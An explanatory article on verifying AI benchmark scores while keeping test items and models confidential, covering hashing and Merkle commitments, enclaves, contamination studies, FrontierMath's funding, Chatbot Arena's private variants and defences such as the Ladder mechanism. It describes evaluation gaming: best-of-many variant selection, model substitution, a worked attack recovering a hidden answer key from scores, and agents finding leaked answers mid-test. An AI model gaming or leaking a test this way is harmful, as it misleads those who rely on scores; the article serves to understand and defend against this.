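# Keeping benchmark data and model outputs confidential while letting others verify the results

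## What is kept secret, what must be checked, and the basic tools

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure what an AI model can do. Developers report benchmark scores in their release announcements, and customers choose between products partly based on those scores. But many benchmark owners don't publish their questions, and most companies with leading models keep the models on their own servers, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. They must trust the score unless someone finds a way to check it without seeing the secret material. People have tried published fingerprints of hidden files, random inspection, nullifiers (tags that expose a second use of a secret without revealing whose secret it is), cryptographic proofs, protected hardware and outside readers of confidential reports.

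Suppose an institute has written 500 mathematics problems and published none of them. A company announces that its new model solved 410 of them, or 82 percent. The institute will not show the problems, because published problems end up in training data. The company will not hand over the model, because a copy would be very valuable to a competitor. A reader who wants to check the claim can neither read the problems nor run the model. The institute and the company are both holders, meaning parties with secret data. The reader is a verifier, meaning anyone who checks a claim about secret data without receiving all of it. A benchmark item is one problem together with its reference answer or scoring rule.

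### Three kinds of secret

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) use set notation to describe this standoff in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. P_M is the information that a model owner M wants to keep from an evaluator E, and R_E is the information that E needs from M. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap. It becomes a mutual privacy problem when M also needs something that E wants to keep private. Model owners want assurance that testers stay within agreed bounds and guard what they learn. The obvious way to get it is to watch the testers work, which exposes the test questions even though owners seldom need to read them.

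Test owners hide their items mainly from developers, and they hide them from the public because whatever is public reaches developers. Some items, such as tasks that measure skill at cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. Running a test can leak it, because outside evaluators usually send their questions through an API, an interface for querying a model over the internet, to machines the developer operates. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully hidden set.

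Model outputs, the text a model produces in reply, are sensitive for both the benchmark owner and the model developer. A worked solution to a hidden problem gives away most of the problem, so publishing full transcripts reveals most of the test. A developer's model may find an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, and the write-up would help attackers until somebody repairs it. Outsiders have even used the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words to work out its hidden dimension, a basic fact about its internal size. Evaluators want those same probabilities because, with them, a statistically reliable score takes fewer repeated runs.

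The remaining secrets are facts about the model itself. Developers guard the weights, the numbers that training produces, against thieves and rivals; training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. They keep architecture and training methods from competitors, and details of safeguards from people who might try to bypass them. Training data can be a commercial asset, and it can also be a legal liability if it contains copyrighted or personal material. A developer may also know of a capability that it has not announced. But an evaluator often cannot interpret a result without some of these facts. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. This is less impressive given that programmers had posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, which may have been in the training data.

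Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, acknowledge that private benchmarks reduce leakage but object that they leave one curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring. Bucknall and colleagues consider a similar objection, that evaluators should work in the open so that others can judge the quality of their work. They suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators instead, though the public would then have to trust that body.

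### What contamination does to a score

The main argument for hiding test items is that it helps prevent contamination, which occurs when items or their answers reach a model before the test, usually through its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as poorly as models trained on none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

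The team then changed only the wording of the problems, and separately only the numbers. Either change lowered scores to the level of clean models, 0.04 percent or less. The models had memorized solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over. The memorized solutions were also fragile. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random, roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

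Contamination showed up much earlier in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the reference solutions word by word. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computation spent on training, R is the number of leaked copies, and E(R) is the floor that no amount of computation gets below. The floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. A single copy was enough to bring almost every model below the floor for clean training. If the curve holds far outside the range they tested, one leaked copy did more for the loss than unlimited clean training could have done, although at that dose the test score had barely moved.

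The threshold of 100 copies does not transfer to large models. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), and the largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2 percent of its training text. A commercial training set is unlikely to contain one benchmark in that proportion by accident. Larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, but adding fresh text erased their advantage sooner.

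Commercial models are contaminated too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public code, and developers long treated it as a standard measure. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for 15 turns. In some cases, all three reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

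In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' accuracy on original test items and on paraphrases of them. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on leaked tests scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals, after correction for differences in difficulty. Among 47 public models, however, the originals and paraphrases gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If every developer's training data contains the same leaked test to the same degree, all the scores rise together.

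Those 47 models are old by now, from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and comparison with paraphrases doesn't catch a developer who trains on paraphrases. Cheating could also move a single model far up a ranking. Xiao and Cheng added a deliberately contaminated model to the ranking for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it dropped 17 places when they switched to paraphrased items. Even so, a reader who only wants to know which of several models is better can often tolerate contamination. The full inflation matters when the claim is about an absolute level, such as "82 percent".

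### Five claims behind one number

Keeping the problems hidden protects the score against contamination and leaves the reader with nothing to inspect. "82 percent" bundles five claims, each of which can fail while the others hold:

1. The owner fixed the test in advance.
2. The items are sound.
3. The tester ran the named model.
4. The tester computed the score correctly.
5. Nobody left out worse results.

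An owner who can still alter the test after seeing the answers can change the score without changing any answers. If the institute removes 20 of the 90 failed problems as ambiguous, the score rises from 410 out of 500 (82 percent) to 410 out of 480 (85 percent). Selecting problems before the official run can also distort a comparison. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. Any new model then has an advantage over those five, even if it is no more capable.

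Benchmark tasks are often unsound. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, not counting any flaws in the tasks that weren't reviewed. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks were broken too.

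*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports major issues in 25.7 percent of them. The rate was 13.2 percent for mathematics and 42.2 percent for safety and alignment. Auditors found such flaws by reading the items, which outsiders can't do when the owner keeps a test hidden.

Outsiders can't easily establish whether a tester ran the named model. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the team behind Llama 4, a model family Meta released in 2025, used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Customers face the same uncertainty. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes an auditor who must decide from replies alone whether they come from the advertised model or a cheaper one, such as a version with 8 billion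 parameters instead of 70 billion. A provider can also substitute the model on only a fraction of requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single reply will reveal this. Detection is harder still because honest providers may use different settings, which also change how a model's replies look.

A developer could also pass the test with one version of a model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. A developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machines.

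Scoring errors can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in how EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, checked mathematical answers. The program marked only about 70 percent of the benchmark's own reference solutions correct. Until they worked with its developers to fix the bug, a flawless set of answers could have scored lower than the 82 percent in the example.

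An accurate score can also mislead if it is the best of many and the others are not published. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Suppose 27 variants each have a long-run success rate of 80 percent and are tested on the 500 problems. If chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the usual sampling error for that many questions, the best score will be between 83 and 84 percent on average.

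### Hashes, salts and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash. NIST, the US standards agency, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, SHA-256 has about 128 bits of collision resistance, which means that finding two inputs with the same hash would take roughly 2^128 attempts.

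A benchmark owner could therefore publish the hash of a question file today and release the file next year, and anyone could confirm that it had not changed. But publishing the hash of a short secret reveals the secret. If the answer to a problem is 417 and readers know that all answers are integers from 0 to 999, anyone can hash the 1,000 candidates and see which hash matches the published one. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, make the same point about companies that call hashed personal data anonymous, noting that a computer can find the Social Security number behind a hash in seconds by trying every possible number.

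The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the holder mixes in before hashing. The holder publishes

c = H(salt, message)

where H is the hash function and the message here is 417. With a random salt of 256 bits, a guesser would have to try every answer with every salt, 1,000 × 2^256 combinations. Later the holder discloses the salt and the message, which together form the opening, and anyone can recompute c and compare.

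The published value c is a commitment, which must be both hiding and binding (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). It is hiding if it reveals nothing about the message, and binding if the holder cannot open it to a different message. Here the salt hides the message, and the hash function makes the commitment binding. To pass off 418 as the committed answer, the holder would need a second salt that gives the same c, which means finding two inputs with the same hash.

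The salt has to stay secret until the holder opens the commitment, unlike the salts in a password database, which are stored beside the hashes. Each message needs a new salt, because revealing a shared salt for one answer exposes all the others to guessing. The salt should also have a fixed length. Otherwise, the salt "12" with the message "3" would give the same hash input as the salt "1" with the message "23", and the holder could later claim to have committed to either message.

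A commitment mainly helps show that the owner fixed the test in advance, and it does so only if c appeared in a dated place that the owner cannot rewrite. A developer can likewise commit to its model's weights, which gives later checks of the named model a fixed reference. A commitment cannot show that the test is sound, because an owner can commit to a broken question as easily as to a good one. It also does not stop an owner from publishing commitments to ten versions of a test and opening the most convenient one, so a verifier needs to know how many commitments there were.

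### Merkle trees

Someone who commits to a whole file must reveal the whole file to prove what they committed to. Owners of hidden tests often want to show one item and keep the rest secret. Wohnig and colleagues, for instance, propose that test authors commit to their items and later reveal a randomly chosen part for inspection. A Merkle tree lets them do this with a single published hash, the Merkle root.

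Take eight items. The owner computes a salted commitment for each, c1 to c8, then hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left:

```
                        root
                 /                \
            c1234                  c5678
           /     \                /     \
        c12       c34          c56       c78
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
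      c1   c2   c3   c4      c5   c6   c7   c8
```

Here c12 = H(c1, c2), c1234 = H(c12, c34), and so on up to root = H(c1234, c5678). The owner publishes only the root. To open item 6, the owner discloses the item, its salt and three sibling hashes: c5, c78 and c1234. The verifier then computes

- c6 = H(salt6, item6)
- c56 = H(c5, c6)
- c5678 = H(c56, c78)
- root = H(c1234, c5678)

and compares the last value with the published root. If they match, item 6 was in the list, in sixth place, when the owner published the root. The other seven items stay hidden, provided each has its own salt. Without salts, c5 would be a plain hash of item 5, and a verifier could test guesses against it.

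The number of sibling hashes grows with the logarithm of the list's length, from 10 for 1,024 items to 20 for about a million. The owner cannot prove that two different items are at the same position in the list, a property cryptographers call position binding. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) describes it among the tools for a protocol in which a model owner and a data seller work out what the data is worth while each keeps their own asset private.

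Merkle trees have long been in everyday use outside AI. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs that use them to record the certificates that identify secure websites. Two details also matter for benchmarks. The log adds one prefix to the data before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so that a cheat can't present a value from the middle of the tree as an entry. They also warn that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people. A benchmark owner could likewise give verifiers different roots, so all verifiers need to see the same one.

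### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves

With hashes alone, a holder has to disclose an item before anyone can check it. A zero-knowledge proof is meant to let the holder convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. For the 500 problems, the statement might be that the model behind one published commitment correctly answers 410 of the items behind another. That would verify which model was used and that the score was computed correctly, but not whether the problems are any good or whether the company had tried 26 other models first. As of 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no one who had combined such proofs into a complete chain from training data to a model's answer.

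A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The institute would send in its problems and the company its model, an agreed program would run the test, and only the score would come out. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software the enclave is running, so each side can check the program before handing anything over. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and rely on the program having no faults. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration from 2024 that could run only benchmarks. The evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

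## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: hidden tests taken on trust

The simplest way to run a hidden test is for its owner to keep the test items secret and for everyone else to trust the owner. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, both worked this way. In both cases, outsiders learned late that some AI developers had access that others lacked.

### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

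FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original problems from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept almost all of it private so that developers could not train on it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2 percent. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

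Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement either. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, they had been told not to email problems or type them into shared online editors. They had also signed non-disclosure agreements, but these covered only the problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported, and most contributors believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

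Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* made the terms of the deal public. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

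Epoch AI conceded that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI commented on the LessWrong post that staff had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, but had not done so consistently or named the lab. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a condition of the agreement.

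### A verbal promise not to train

OpenAI had the solutions, so the test's value depended on how OpenAI used them. Besiroglu said there was a "verbal agreement" not to use them in training. Some readers urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had complied and people often train on data without noticing. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) see the same weakness in formal contracts and in promises not to log test questions. Even a developer that means to comply can accidentally include the data in a later training run.

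A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many small models and intermediate versions and keeping the changes that help. Several commenters thought that this mattered more than training, and that OpenAI would have learned much less if Epoch AI had tested only finished models. An OpenAI researcher denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3. That is plausible for o3, because OpenAI announced it about six weeks after the benchmark appeared, but OpenAI would have had more time to use the data for later models.

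There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Expert problems are expensive, and one commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that the total cost was between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. The deal left Epoch AI free to publish results its sponsor might dislike. Besiroglu also argued that developers benefit greatly from tests their models have never seen.

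Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's score was genuine and that the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results. The incentive argument is weak because OpenAI had used the score to promote o3. Glazer also said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

### A held-out set with known questions

The held-out set was supposed to make that test possible. If a model has memorized the solutions its developer received, it should do worse on problems whose solutions the developer never saw. But Epoch AI's first accounts of the set conflicted. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Glazer said the team was still developing it and that OpenAI's model would have no prior exposure to the problems.

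Epoch AI then published terms under which OpenAI would receive the problem statements and only the solutions would stay hidden. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was not the test Glazer had promised. He had a point, because a company that knows the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them, and the advertised fee for writing a FrontierMath problem was only $300 to $1,000.

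Epoch AI later added a set of 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and renamed the original 300 Tiers 1–3. It withheld the statements and solutions of 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. The statements can still leak through the API when Epoch AI tests a closed model. For data security, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on another company's machines, but it can't do that with an OpenAI model whose weights haven't been released.

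### From 25 percent to 98 percent

Epoch AI published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that the model scored about 10 percent, less than half of what OpenAI had announced in December. The method notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* give three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and work in steps) or let the model compute for longer. The difference may also come from the problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

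The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, as saying that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computation than the one it tested. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result. The two scores could therefore differ without OpenAI having cheated or lied. But a customer who read "25 percent" in December could not have known that the score came from a larger model than the one OpenAI would sell.

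OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores also differed for the smaller o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, criticizes this gap of 21 percentage points, with one score about three times the other.

The held-out problems later provided more direct evidence about memorization. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups of problems for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model:

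| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received. A model that had memorized all the available solutions would have scored close to 100 percent in the left column, so these results rule out wholesale memorization but not a modest advantage. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is consistent with anything from no benefit to a benefit of about 25 points.

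According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's Tier 4 score as 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version. The same table gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8 percent, or 36 problems. OpenAI has exclusive access to its share of the solutions, so that access can't explain Anthropic's high score. At most, it might account for some of the four-problem difference.

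Those scores come from a corrected test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. For about a year and a half, people had compared models on a benchmark with far more flaws than they could have known about. Publishing the problems might have exposed some flaws sooner, although the second LessWrong post points out that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated and that apparently nobody had told Epoch AI.

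### Chatbot Arena's private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena or simply Arena, has no fixed set of items. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. In the usual scaling, the probability that model A beats model B is

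P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64 percent of the time.

Developers can't memorize the answers to requests that nobody has written yet. But Chatbot Arena's operators let some developers test unreleased models under false names, see the results and withdraw models without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues studied this practice by combining records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They identified private models partly by collecting votes on the site and asking models which company had made them. They found 27 variants that Meta tested before a release, the most from any developer. They also submitted their own private variants and ran simulations, and both showed that choosing the best of several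 variants raised the final rating.

Access to the requests was also unequal. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 percent. Developers can train on the requests they receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This shows that the data helps with Arena-style requests, but not that the model became better at anything else.

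Several members of the team work at Cohere, which has models in the ranking. They began the study because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models. They disclose this, and the counts come largely from data that others can inspect, but Cohere had an obvious interest in the result.

According to The Decoder, the operators replied that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases, and that submitting many variants does not automatically give an advantage. The programmer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the fact that a developer can still submit dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and hide the rest.

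LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that selection bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes. It also promises to state openly that all developers may test several variants and, if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model has 2,000 fresh votes.

### The best of 27

Part of this disagreement can be settled by calculation. If 27 variants are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured rating will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the variants' shared true rating.

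With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.1 percentage points, or 8 rating points. The best of 27 equal variants would start with a rating about 16 points too high. The effect grows slowly with the number of variants, so most of it comes from the first few:

| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
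| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 16 |

The operators are right that new votes dilute this error. If they pool old and new votes, 2,000 new votes cut the error from 16 points to 8, and 18,000 cut it to less than 2. But half the error would remain when the "provisional" label came off, unless the operators discarded the votes from the testing phase. A developer could also test exactly 10 variants, avoid the label and keep three quarters of the advantage. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting developers to about three variants at a time and permanently publishing every score.

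In practice, the variants probably differ in quality, so the developer finds a model that Arena's voters do prefer, and new votes will confirm it. One could call that legitimate product testing. The rating accurately reflects voters' preference, but it becomes a worse guide to how the model performs elsewhere, because the developer chose the model for its appeal to this audience. Without the other 26 scores, outsiders can't tell how much of the lead came from this kind of selection.

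### How scores leak a hidden test

Participants can learn more from feedback by combining the scores of many submissions than by just choosing the best one. They can even reconstruct part of a hidden answer key without seeing the questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described such an attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions.

Take a test of n = 1,000 yes/no items. The attacker fills in k = 500 answer sheets by flipping coins, submits them all and learns each score. A random sheet gets about 500 items right, but chance pushes some higher and others lower. A sheet with 513 correct answers agrees with the key slightly more often than not. A sheet with 487 is just as useful, because inverting every answer turns it into a sheet with 513. After the attacker has inverted every sheet that scored below half, the average accuracy of a sheet is

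p = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

or 51.3 percent for 1,000 items. The attacker then answers each item by majority vote among the 500 sheets. On any one item, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by k·√(2/(πn)) on average, which is about 12.6 votes here. The random variation in that margin is about √k, or 22.4 votes. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that the majority is right:

expected accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

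where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For n = 1,000 and k = 500, this gives Φ(0.56), or 71 percent. On fresh items the same method would score 50 percent, since the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

An attacker could reach about 55 percent with only 27 sheets, compared with 53 percent from picking the best of them. The attacker needs to know only whether each sheet scored above or below half, not its exact score.

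Coin flips would not work on FrontierMath, where an answer is often a very large number. But scores still leak information about the hidden problems when a developer tests many versions of a model on them and keeps the changes that seem to help. On 290 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points. If 27 changes had no real effect and their results varied independently, the best would still appear to add about 6 points. The actual figure would be smaller because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems. Promises about training data do not cover this leak, and the developer may not notice it.

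### The Ladder mechanism

An owner can limit the number of submissions, but this works only if participants cannot return under other names. The owner can also reveal less about each submission. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder mechanism, in which the owner displays only the best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. The owner then rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step.

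With a step of 10 percentage points on the 1,000-item test, the score of the attacker's first random sheet would almost certainly be displayed as 50 percent. A later sheet would have to score above 60 percent to change the display, over six standard errors above chance. The attacker would see "50 percent" 500 times and learn nothing about which sheets to invert.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the displayed score probably stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, even if participants base each submission on all earlier feedback. The error is at most of the order of

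(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where k is now the number of submissions from everyone. With exact scores, the coin-flip attack produces an error that grows roughly with √(k/n), so 100 times as many submissions make it about 10 times as large until it nears its ceiling. Under the Ladder, the number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, and 100 times as many barely matter.

This protection makes scores much less precise. For 1,000 items, n^(−1/3) is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and the logarithm makes it larger still. The sampling error of a single score on such a test is only about 1.6 points. With a 10-point step, a developer whose model improved from 82 to 87 percent would see 80 percent both times. Bringing n^(−1/3) down to one point would take a million items, far more than experts could write for a benchmark like FrontierMath.

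The guarantee covers the worst case, so an owner may be able to use smaller steps in practice. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that calculates the step from the data and shows a new score only when the improvement is larger than its standard error. On submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, this version produced a ranking close to the original.

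### The reusable holdout

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed a method that gives more feedback. It needs an open set of items that the developer can study and a hidden set, from the same source, that the owner keeps. When the developer submits a model, the owner scores it on both. If the two scores are close, the owner reports only the open score, which the developer could already have calculated. If they differ by more than a threshold, the owner reports the hidden score with a small random error added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the owner stops answering.

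The owner also adds random noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden item has much influence on any reply. This is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published results can reveal about one entry in a dataset. Dwork and colleagues proved that such replies stay close to the score the model would get on new items. The number of hidden items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions and roughly with the square root of the budget. A developer can therefore make very many submissions if its open score rarely departs from its hidden one.

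In one experiment, the team generated 10,000 examples with random labels, so no method could truly do better than 50 percent. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary hidden set to choose variables got an apparent accuracy of more than 60 percent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The threshold was 4 percentage points and the added noise about 1 point, so a developer could not rely on smaller differences.

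FrontierMath has an open part for OpenAI and a held-out part, but the held-out part is too small for this method. A score on 53 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would often trigger a 4-point threshold. Halving the error would take roughly four times as many problems. Neither method can help once a developer has the solutions, and neither can force a company to publish the scores of variants it never released. Outsiders would also have to trust the owner to apply the rule correctly, because the owner must hide the exact scores that would reveal a mistake.

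## BrowseComp, Hashmarks and P4Bench: public questions with hidden answers

Hiding a whole test also hides its mistakes, as the late corrections to FrontierMath showed. A compromise is to publish the questions and hide only the answers. Anyone can then read the questions, report flaws and run them on a model. But whoever scores the replies needs something to compare them with, and that may reveal the answers.

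OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of web research, with encrypted answers and the key to decrypt them. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing only hashes of the answers, using a hash function that is slow to compute. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) publishes no answers in any form and asks anyone who solves a problem for a zero-knowledge proof.

### BrowseComp's published key

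InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) describes 1,266 problems that have short answers but may require visiting tens or even hundreds of websites to solve. A problem in the same style, but not from the benchmark, is to name a 1995 film starring an actress who later married the man who scored the last goal of the 1998 football World Cup. The answer is *La nouvelle tribu*.

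OpenAI encrypted every BrowseComp entry. According to Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a page in a UK government collection of AI tests, each entry also contains the string that serves as its key. Programs that copy web pages into training data therefore pick up text that is unreadable until somebody decrypts it. A determined reader can still decrypt the entries, since everyone who runs the test has to do so and the software is public.

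Because the test is open, outsiders could check OpenAI's scores without asking permission. Inspect Evals measured 0.9 percent for GPT-4o without browsing, where OpenAI had reported 0.6 percent, and 10 percent for o1, where OpenAI had reported 9.9 percent. The o1 check covered only the first 100 questions, so its standard error is 3 points. A full run would have cost an estimated $350 to $400, too much for people paying for it themselves.

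Every such run also creates new copies of the decrypted questions and answers. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), a paper on search agents, warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose them.

### Finding the answers during the test

A model with web access can come across leaked answers during a test, even if its training data was clean. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. In the mildest, the search results include pages about the benchmark. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source, but not the answer. In the worst, the page contains both the question and the answer.

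They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source research agent, on six sets of medical questions. For MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. When an agent found a leaked answer, it answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old set.

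The effect on scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4 percent on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark pages turned up (20.8 percent). But those 77 questions may be harder than the others. On MedQA, the score was lower on all questions (91.3 percent) than on those without benchmark pages (92.8 percent). The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions, which can have added at most 2 points to its score.

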